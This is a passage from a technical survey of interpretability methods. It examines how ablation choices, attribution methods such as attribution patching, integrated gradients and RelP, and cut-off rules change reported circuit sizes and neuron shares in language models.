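Corrupting S in a clean run tests necessity, because the rest of the network still has the correct information and fails only if it needs S. Corrupting everything except S tests sufficiency, because information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through S.

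The earlier example of "are" and "is" showed that restoring S in a corrupted run is an easier test than sufficiency. It can also give a different count. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize".

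Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so this experiment finds two components. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron is enough to produce "Prize", but restoring the head is not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. This second experiment finds only one component, so the estimated share is half as large. With redundant components, such as neurons A and B in the earlier example, restoring finds more components than corrupting does.

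*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers for calling a set of components "the" mechanism after patching it changes the output. This result shows that the set can influence the behaviour, but other sets may also be able to. The paper proposes testing both corruption and restoration.

Tests that keep only a chosen set of components can also conflict with tests that remove it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares ways of choosing attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On several languages, the heads chosen by one method preserved the most accuracy when all other heads were set to zero, but removing them did much less damage than removing the heads in the proposed circuit. Other heads may have been able to do the same work, or setting the rest to zero may have removed heads that interfered with the answer.

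### Faithfulness and completeness

The faithfulness and completeness scores defined earlier turn these tests into numbers. Both subtract a floor, the value of the measure with every component ablated, from the top and the bottom of the fraction. That floor depends on the replacement. If every component takes its value from the paired prompt, the model will prefer the paired prompt's answer, so the floor is negative. The following invented results show the effect:

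| | Mean ablation | Counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 4 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | −4 |
| Only S intact | 3 | 2 |
| Only S ablated | 1 | −1 |
| Faithfulness | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Completeness | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| "Only S intact" as a percentage of the full model | 75% | 50% |

Faithfulness is the same in both columns, but the simple percentage in the last row, which ignores the floor, falls by a third. Floors also differ in practice. Miller and colleagues tested a model on which of three sports famous athletes play. With everything ablated, the model scored about 33% under mean ablation, which is chance, and 0% when the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

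The formula works only if the floor and the test ablate components from the same set. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, the floor is the model with all attention heads and MLP neurons ablated, but the test ablates only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. The circuit's score therefore includes whatever the attention heads and earlier MLP neurons contribute. If these alone produced half of the signal, an empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.5.

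Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated components made the correct answer less likely. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that researchers use the score for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help performance, so a score of 1.2 is better than 0.9. Others want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses, so 0.9 is better because it is closer to 1. The benchmark reports a separate score for each purpose.

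### How far one circuit's score can move

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define an ablation:

- the unit (heads, neurons or features, for example)
- whether to overwrite a component's whole output, a single connection between two components, or an entire path through the network
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
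- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything else

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Their main test uses the most studied circuit in any language model, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. To measure this, they replaced the outputs of all other attention heads with averages over prompts containing unrelated names. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit did not include them.

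Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several ways. Overwriting individual connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially, and the median was well above 100% when this was done at the circuit's own token positions. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did using activations from single prompts instead of averages, though the latter effect was statistically significant only for whole outputs. Across these combinations, scores ranged from below 0%, where the model preferred the wrong name, to above 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average, and it was higher when the two names came in one order than in the other.

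A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the results before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit gives 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the other order. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average does not mean that the circuit matches the model on a typical prompt.

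The circuit that scored 87% could have scored low enough to count as a failure, or above 100%, if its discoverers had tested it differently. Miller and colleagues argue that the discoverers might then have included different connections, which would have changed the circuit's share of the network as well as its score.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in the prompt. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits contained about 2.8% of the connections. These circuits gave the right answer 88% of the time when the other connections carried activations from corrupted prompts. When the other connections were zero-ablated instead, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. Under mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across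 the five models.

Many researchers select specific connections but, when testing the circuit, leave intact every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Makou and colleagues also measured the effect of this more permissive test on the core of connections that the circuits had in common. It raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. If a paper reports a share of connections but tests whole components, its faithfulness score is for a larger circuit than the one used to calculate the share.

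Makou and colleagues found separate circuits for rare and common words, then took the core that the circuits shared and added the connections unique to each. Each set of added connections helped slightly more on the kind of word it had been selected for. This difference was statistically significant with activations from corrupted prompts but not under zero or mean ablation, and they attribute the apparent specialisation to the ablation method. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. In the three largest models, the difference was larger under mean ablation (about 5 to 7 points) than with corrupted-prompt activations (2 to 3 points), and zero ablation had damaged those models too much for a useful comparison.

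In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) give the best evidence that the replacement value sometimes matters little. They removed sets of components in five models on six tasks, using both zero and mean ablation. The accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on how they ranked the neurons. They measured necessity as the accuracy lost beyond that lost from removing a random set of the same size. The neuron sets' average necessity was 0.49 under both methods for one ranking, and 0.50 and 0.45 for the other. But the two methods differed more in the instruction-tuned Llama model, where the neurons chosen by the second ranking had a necessity of 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

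Li and Subramani's conclusions about which kinds of circuit matter still hold after the change of method. But they selected the circuits before the ablation, taking the top 10% of components by attribution score on each prompt, so the ablation could not affect how many components they counted. Their result supports the claim that the effect of ablating a given set is stable, but not that a share determined by an ablation test is stable.

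The *MIB* benchmark shows that the choice of replacement value can affect which circuit a search finds. Mueller and colleagues ranked connections using mean, optimal or counterfactual replacements, then tested all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ones. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues had expected counterfactual values to do best, because the search and the test then used the same type of replacement. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the three methods were nearly equal, at 0.15 to 0.18.

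### Can the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that the right ablation depends on the question being studied. This is a reply to one response to these results, that no replacement is correct and a share therefore has no definite value. They recommend zero ablation for including the mechanism by which GPT-2 determines that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation for finding only the mechanism that picks the right name once a name is due. On this view, neither circuit is wrong, and the researcher has to state which task the circuit is for.

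They support this with a small transformer compiled from explicit instructions, so they knew its correct algorithm. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every input of a given length, so replacing this connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. It is included if the activation is set to zero instead, because that destroys the position information.

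Earlier researchers tested three search algorithms that replaced activations with those from other inputs, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared the results with the correct circuit for that type of replacement and found that all three algorithms had recovered it perfectly.

This is a convincing defence of circuits, and it justifies reporting a percentage if the test conditions are stated with it. Arora and colleagues, for example, used mean ablation to test their circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement. They claim that these neurons are enough to choose between a singular and a plural verb while the other MLP neurons are held at their average values. The count can leave out components that do the same thing in every sentence, such as those signalling that a verb is due. A claim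 about the share of neurons responsible for grammar would be much broader.

The defence does not cover every choice that affects the score. Some choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues themselves say that researchers should test a circuit of connections by ablating connections, and a circuit with specified token positions by ablating at those positions. Other choices do not correspond to different tasks. Identifying the indirect object is the same task whether researchers take percentages before or after averaging, and whether they use a mean over seven prompts or 100. Damage from spoofing is not part of any task either. For these choices, stating the method makes the result reproducible, but the researcher still has to show that the share stays about the same when the choice changes.

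Shares measured with different ablation methods aren't directly comparable, even when each study states its method. If one study finds that 1% of connections are enough for one behaviour under optimal ablation, and another finds that 3% are enough for a second behaviour under resampling, the first behaviour may not be more localised than the second. Comparing them requires measuring both behaviours with the same ablation method, and preferably with more than one.

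## Scoring every component at once: gradients, contrasts and probes

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so patching each of them on 300 pairs of sentences would take almost 138 million runs. At 100 runs a second, this would take 16 days for one type of sentence. Patching each neuron separately at every token position would multiply the time by the length of the prompt.

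Researchers therefore score all components with a faster method and run exact tests only on a short list. Some faster methods estimate the effect of patching each component. Others only measure whether a component's activation correlates with the behaviour. The scores determine which components reach the short list, so they affect the final percentage even if every later test is exact.

### Attribution patching

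Let m(a) be the measure of the behaviour as a function of one neuron's activation a, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Patching replaces a with a′, the neuron's value on the other prompt. A Taylor expansion gives the effect as

m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) × m′(a) + ½ (a′ − a)² × m″(a) + higher-order terms

where m′ is the gradient (the slope of m) and m″ is the curvature (how fast the slope changes). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, keeps only the first term:

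estimated effect = activation difference × gradient

One run on each prompt gives the activation differences for all neurons, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the gradients. This takes three passes per pair of prompts instead of hundreds of thousands. For the earlier neuron that fell from 6 to 2 and added 0.5 to the logit difference per unit, the estimated effect is −4 × 0.5 = −2. This estimate is exact because the logit difference in that example changes linearly with the neuron's activation.

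The same calculation works for connections between components. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes node attribution patching, which scores components, from edge attribution patching, which scores the connections.

### Integrated gradients

The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose a researcher patches an activation from 1 to 0. If the measure is m = min(a, 0.5), it stops rising once a reaches 0.5, so a small change at a = 1 has no effect. If the measure is m = max(0, a − 0.5), it is flat until a reaches 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 1.

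| | m = min(a, 0.5) | m = max(0, a − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| m at a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| m at a = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True fall in m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at a = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall estimated by attribution patching | 0 | 1 |
| Fall estimated by integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, attribution patching would count only one of two neurons that matter equally.

Integrated gradients multiplies the activation difference by the *average* gradient along the path from a′ to a. In both examples the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the estimate is 0.5. For a single activation this always gives the true effect, because adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change. In practice, researchers calculate the slope at a few points. With five points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the estimates for the two examples would be 0.4 and 0.6 instead of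 0.5.

Keeping the guarantee takes a lot of compute, because every component needs its own path. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) put the compute at about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model. Mueller and colleagues tested two versions that need less compute: one moves all the activations in a layer together, and the other moves the input embeddings and lets every activation follow. Since other components change at the same time, neither version is certain to give the effect of patching one component alone.

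### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects, was 15–22% on indirect object identification and 42–69% on fact recall. Fact recall was also a harsher test, because they corrupted its prompts with a random token instead of swapping two names.

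The estimates can rank components much more accurately than they measure the size of each effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the average error on factual recall was 52%, but the rank correlation with exact patching was 0.72, the highest reported. A share defined as the top 0.1% of a ranking should therefore be less sensitive to these errors than one defined by a minimum effect. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads for indirect object identification. It ranked the missing head 27th instead of 7th because its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small.

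Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component rather than to the component's own activation function. They correct it by computing the curvature term for the whole network. Applying the correction in five small steps along the path reduced the error in GPT-2 from 18% to 3%. Applying it in one step is riskier. In Pythia-410M, this raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large for an estimate made at one point. A one-step correction also would not help with min(a, 0.5), since the curvature at a = 1 is zero.

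For MLP neurons measured after their activation function, as they are for most published percentages, the correction removed only 2–7% of the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the nearly linear effect of these neurons. If they are right, neuron counts would be more reliable, but the correction could also have removed so little because it misses the kind of error that remains.

A few exact measurements can also correct many estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt most errors have the same sign. They patch a sample of neurons with both high and low scores, take the median error and add it to the estimates for all unpatched neurons. They use the remaining time to patch the highest-scoring neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than when they used the same total time to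 patch only the highest-scoring neurons.

Adding the same amount to every estimate does not change the order of the unpatched neurons, but it can change how many exceed a fixed effect size. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and the median error is +0.01. Unpatched neurons with estimates between 0.04 and 0.05 then count as responsible, and there may be thousands of them if the ranking has a long tail.

### RelP

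RelP (relevance patching) runs the model normally, but when computing gradients it replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the current prompt.

For example, many current models use the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −2, σ(x) is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. RelP treats 0.119 as a constant, so its slope is 0.119. The true slope is −0.091, because the curve is still falling at x = −2. If a researcher patches x to 0, the output rises by 0.238. RelP's estimate is 2 × 0.119 = 0.238, while the ordinary gradient gives 2 × −0.091 = −0.18, which has the wrong sign.

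RelP also holds attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation layers constant. Where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, RelP halves the gradient. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example. An input of 3 produces 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, and the model multiplies these to get 180. Setting the input to 0 removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, twice the actual effect, because it counts the input once through each factor.

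These replacements introduce errors. RelP replaces an activation function with a straight line from the origin to the current point, which is exact only for patches to zero. In the min(a, 0.5) example, lowering the activation from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the output, but this kind of line predicts a fall of 0.25. RelP also treats attention weights as constant, so a neuron that matters only by changing where later heads attend gets a score of zero. Edin and colleagues criticise an older method for losing this information in the same way.

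RelP can still be far more accurate than the ordinary gradient. On 100 prompts for indirect object identification, *RelP* reports a correlation with exact patching of 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. These scores are for whole MLP blocks, so they do not show how well RelP ranks single neurons.

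Arora and colleagues used RelP to find a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. When they ranked the neurons by integrated gradients instead, using ten backward passes rather than one, they needed more neurons to do as well. They tested both rankings on the original model with the same held-out sentences and the same mean ablation, so the difference in the count comes entirely from the ranking.

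Two hundred neurons are at most 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons. Integrated gradients would have given a larger share for the same behaviour, model and test. A share found by ranking is an upper limit on the smallest share that would pass the test, because a better ranking might need fewer components.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares attribution methods at several cut-offs rather than one. Each method ranks the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and the benchmark measures faithfulness when only the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on are kept. It summarises the results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness, so higher is better, and it can exceed 1. The circuit-model distance is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so lower is better.

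The table gives averages over five tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. The distances come from Arora and colleagues, and the ratios come from Edin and colleagues, who developed GIM. Like RelP, GIM holds normalisation constant and halves products, but it keeps gradients through attention and adjusts them to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together.

| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Performance ratio (higher is better) |
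|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Attribution patching | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, by layer | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients, from the inputs | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| RelP | 0.08 | – |
| GIM | – | 1.66 |

Plain attribution patching ties for the best distance but is well behind on the performance ratio. Edin and colleagues suggest that such differences can arise because the ratio depends on telling helpful connections from harmful ones, whereas they rank connections by absolute size when they compute the distance. GIM was about as good as integrated gradients on distance. Across all the models in the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients from the inputs performed best among the methods they tested.

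Teams in a 2025 competition improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the rankings of four methods raised the performance ratio for indirect object identification in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team removed connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and also changed how it selected from the rest. Its distance was between 0.01 and 0.08 in eight of nine settings, but 0.45 in the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain attribution patching had a distance of 0.09.

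Exact patching does not always give the best results. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B, ranking connections by their exact effects gave a worse distance (0.49) than attribution patching (0.15). Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. Exact patching scored a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, while the layer version of integrated gradients did so 81% of the time. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

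GIM's estimates for single attention heads, by contrast, were significantly worse than those of attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them, yet GIM finds better circuits on the benchmark. Accuracy on single components is therefore a poor guide to which method will find the smallest working set.

The benchmark is a limited guide to neuron percentages. It ranks connections between large components, whereas RelP's advantage over integrated gradients was clearest for single neurons. It also averages over circuit sizes from 0% to 100% of the connections, so circuits below 1% make up only about 1% of the score. A method could score well even if it is poor at finding a circuit made up of 0.1% of the connections.

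### Attribution to learned features

Attribution methods can also score the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations as

activations = feature 1 × its direction + feature 2 × its direction + … + error

where the error is whatever the features fail to reproduce. The score of a feature is the change in its value between the two prompts, times the gradient of m along its direction. The error has a score too, calculated in the same way.

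Suppose three features have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the error has a score of 0.6. The features account for 0.9 of a total of 1.5, or 60%. Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer for the residual stream, so three features would be less than 0.01% of one layer's features. Reporting only this last percentage would leave out the 40% of the estimated effect that the features don't explain.

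Researchers often include the error term in the circuit as a single component if its score passes the cut-off, although in Llama 3.1 8B it is a vector of 4,096 numbers. For the feature circuits in Pythia-70M, *RelP* found that removing the error terms of the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The small number of features in those circuits therefore does not measure everything the model needs for the task. A fair comparison with neurons should report the result with and without the error terms.

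Features have no clear advantage in locating concepts either. In a separate part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues used training to select coordinates that could carry the answer to a science question from one run to another. In Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, this succeeded 82% of the time with plain coordinates of the model's vectors and 70% with autoencoder features.

### Differences in mean activation

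Attribution needs a measure that a gradient can pass through, and usually a pair of prompts. A simpler method needs only a collection of outputs that someone has labelled good or bad. For each neuron i,

score of i = mean activation on good outputs − mean activation on bad outputs

This method suits long reasoning, where minimal pairs are hard to build, and researchers have used it to pick out "reasoning neurons". Unlike attribution patching, it uses the activation difference without the gradient, so it measures how much a neuron's activation changes but not whether the change affects the output. In the small invented network at the start, the unused neuron D would have an attribution score of zero but the largest mean difference between plural and singular subjects.

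The ranking also depends on whether differences are measured in raw activation or in standard deviations. Suppose neuron P's activation averages 10 on correct answers and 9 on wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 5, and neuron Q's averages 0.6 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. P has the larger raw difference (1 against 0.4), but Q has the larger difference in standard deviations (2 against 0.2). Both scores are reasonable, and they could select quite different neurons with a cut-off at the top 0.1%.

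A more serious problem is that correct and wrong answers differ in many ways besides the quality of the reasoning. Questions a model gets right tend to be easier, and may be shorter or contain smaller numbers. A neuron that responds to short texts would then look like a reasoning neuron. Comparing correct and wrong answers to the *same* question removes differences between questions, but this works only for questions the model gets right only some of the time. Cavus and colleagues dropped those questions when they looked for hallucination neurons, so their comparison cannot separate hallucination from whatever makes a question hard.

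### Sparse probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts a behaviour from a model's activations. It gives each neuron i a weight wᵢ, adds up the weighted activations and converts the sum to a probability. A sparse, or L1, probe chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_N|)

Each unit a weight moves away from zero adds λ to the loss, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the prediction error by more than λ per unit. Raising λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights, so the share depends partly on the choice of λ. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe may keep only one, and which one it keeps can change with the data.

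Gao and colleagues selected their hallucination neurons with an L1 probe. For each neuron, they divided the size of its output by the size of the whole layer's output, averaged this over the tokens of the answer, and used the results as the probe's inputs. They selected the neurons with positive weights, whose activity is associated with hallucination. The share of neurons selected ranged from 0.01 per thousand in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.35 per thousand in Mistral 7B. The L1 penalty and the training data also affect how many neurons are selected, so this 35-fold range doesn't show that hallucination is more concentrated in some models than in others.

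To test the selection, Gao and colleagues trained other classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On trivia questions in Llama 3.3 70B, classifiers were right 82.7% of the time with the selected neurons and 68.4% with random ones. The selection also helped on biomedical questions. But the classifiers did well with random neurons too, so information about hallucination is not confined to the selected ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected neurons gave worse results than random ones on questions about things that do not exist, with 43.1% accuracy compared with 50.6%.

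Even a perfect probe would not show that its neurons cause the behaviour. The neurons may carry information that the model never uses, or they may respond to something that also causes the behaviour, such as an unfamiliar topic. They may also respond to the behaviour itself. Gao and colleagues measured activity while the model was producing the answer, so some neurons could have been reacting to a wrong answer that the model had already begun.

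Gao and colleagues accept that prediction shows only correlation, so they also ran the scaling experiment described earlier. Compliance did not rise steadily in every model as they amplified the neurons, and they suspect that strong amplification sometimes pushed the models into abnormal states. The experiment measured compliance, so to support a claim about hallucination, researchers would also need to ablate the neurons on new questions and measure hallucination itself.

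The same test should follow any of these selection methods. It needs a control in which the researcher ablates random sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers and with similar activations, because removing any set of active neurons can do some damage. Testing each of 1,000 shortlisted neurons on 300 prompts takes 300,000 runs, or 50 minutes at the earlier speed. Patching a random sample of neurons from outside the list is also worthwhile. Otherwise, neurons that score zero but have a real effect, like the one in the min(a, 0.5) example, will never be tested.

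## Choosing a cut-off: how a ranking becomes a percentage

A scoring method gives every component a number. To get a percentage from those numbers, a researcher has to draw a line between the components that count and those that don't, usually by one of three rules:

- keep a fixed top percentage of the ranking
- keep every component whose score is above some value
- keep the smallest set, taken from the top of the ranking, that preserves a chosen amount of the behaviour

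When researchers take a fixed top percentage of the ranking, they choose that percentage rather than measure it. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, so they would have selected the same share whether a task depended on ten neurons or on half the network.

With a minimum score, the number of components that pass is a result, not a choice, but it depends on how noisy the scores are. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. If chance lifts one irrelevant neuron in a thousand above the cut-off, about 459 pass, and the share is 0.1% even if no neuron matters. In their work on subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues avoided depending on one cut-off by varying the minimum score and plotting faithfulness and completeness against circuit size. To trace the circuit for a single prompt, however, they needed a definite list. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that they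 cut 257 high-scoring neurons to 23 by manual selection and steering (pushing activations up or down to see how the output changes). This step reduced the share for that prompt by a factor of about 11.

A cut-off that preserves a chosen amount of the behaviour comes closest to what most readers think a percentage means. The researcher still has to choose the amount and decide whether to test the set of components by keeping it or removing it. *Through the Looking Glass* removes the set, which has to change the model's prediction, and compares this with removing the same number of random components.

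### One ranking, several percentages

Suppose a network has ten components, and ablating them one at a time lowers some measure of a behaviour by 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose also that these effects add, which is often false in real networks. The total is 100, so the top two components account for 60% of the behaviour and the top three for 70%.

| Behaviour to preserve | Components needed | Share of the network |
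|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 7 | 70% |
| 95% | 8 | 80% |

All four shares come from the same network and the same ranking. Using a minimum score as the cut-off gives a similar spread. The share is 30% if components must have an effect of at least 10, 60% if the minimum is 5, and 80% if it is 3.

Real networks have many more components, most of them with tiny effects, which can make the problem much worse. Adding 990 components to the example, each with an effect of 0.05, raises the total effect to 149.5. Preserving 60% of that total takes seven components, or 0.7% of the network. Preserving 80% takes all ten original components and 392 of the tiny ones, or 40% of the network. A researcher who kept only components with effects above 1 would report that 1% of the components are responsible, but would leave out a third of the total effect.

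The same thing happens with measured circuits. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text. One copy received ordinary training and the other adversarial training, which disturbs the input embeddings in whatever direction most increases the model's error. Both copies still identified the indirect object in more than 99% of prompts. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections in each copy with integrated gradients and tested circuits of increasing size on 200 prompts.

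| Faithfulness required | Connections needed, ordinary training | Connections needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 (1.6%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12.3%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49.2%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

For the model with ordinary training, raising the requirement from 70% to 95% multiplies the share by 31. The share at 95% is itself approximate, because Elimadi tested only certain sizes. In those tests, 16,000 connections were enough and 8,000 were not, so the true share for this ranking is somewhere between 25% and 49%.

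Which model seems to have the smaller circuit also depends on the requirement. The ordinarily trained model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two tie at 80% and 85%, and the adversarially trained model has a much smaller one above that. The adversarially trained model's advantage at 90% and 95% is well supported, since it appeared in all six adversarially trained versions and again with a different training text. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% is not well supported, because with the other text the adversarially trained model was the one that needed only 512 connections. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit because it reproduces the behaviour too poorly. That is a reasonable convention, but the comparison still depends on the requirement, because the two circuits differ fourfold in size at 90% and not at all at 85%.

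Reporting a share instead of a count can also reverse a comparison. Elimadi also trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and counted the features that made up 90% of the total attribution score. The ordinary model needed 343 features and the adversarially trained one needed 276. As a share of the features active on these prompts, the adversarially trained model's figure was higher, at 23.1% compared with 21.3%. As a share of all 12,288 features in each autoencoder, the ordinary model's was higher, at 2.8% compared with 2.2%. Elimadi prefers the count because it determines how much a person would have to inspect, which is a good reason to publish it next to any share.

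### Circuits that get worse as they grow

"The smallest set that preserves 90%" is ambiguous when a larger circuit can score lower than a smaller one, which happens because some components work against the correct answer. For example, four components ranked by absolute size might have effects of 60, 50, −30 and 20. Keeping the top one gives 60% of the full model's score, the top two give 110%, the top three give 80% and all four give 100%. The share is 50% if it is set where the score first reaches 90%, but 100% if every larger circuit must also reach 90%.

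The score rises and falls most on single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains this by treating the full model and a small circuit as two curves, each a function of the input, that may happen to cross at the prompt the researcher is testing. Adding connections can bring the circuit's curve closer to the model's overall while moving it away at that one point. A tiny circuit that passes on one prompt may therefore have passed by coincidence. Averaging over many prompts makes this less likely, but it doesn't correct for components that lower the score on all of them.

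### The 2026 dispute over neuron sparsity

In late 2026, two groups measured what looks like the same quantity and drew different lessons from it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a technical companion to Cammarata's essay arguing that neural networks are "already clean". Its authors, who include Cammarata, work at Goodfire. For each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they kept the strongest neuron activations in the experts that the router had chosen and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average negative log-likelihood, rose by 2.9%. At that rate, a loss of 2.00 would rise to about 2.06.

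inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, restates the result as 320 neurons kept out of 4,096 in each layer, or 7.8%. In that experiment the 7.8% was the setting and the 2.9% was the measurement. inneratom-ai did the reverse, fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning that every token uses all of the MLP neurons.

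The share fell with size in all four families of dense models. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
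| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The rates of increase are not comparable between families, because the largest Gemma model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the largest Granite model has only four times as many as the smallest Granite. In every family, though, larger models use a larger number of neurons on a given token but a smaller share of their total. They are therefore sparser in the sense of being more selective, but explaining every neuron behind one prediction is harder. The two groups' measurements don't contradict each other on this point.

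They do disagree about what to count in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When its neurons are counted in both the numerator and the denominator, inneratom-ai finds that the same experiment keeps about 18% of the active neurons. This is what we would expect if the shared expert has 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%. If the shared neurons are ranked together with the others, the model needs only 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. All three figures, 7.8%, 18% and 12%, are defensible for one model and one permitted loss, but only the last two cover all the neurons that ran.

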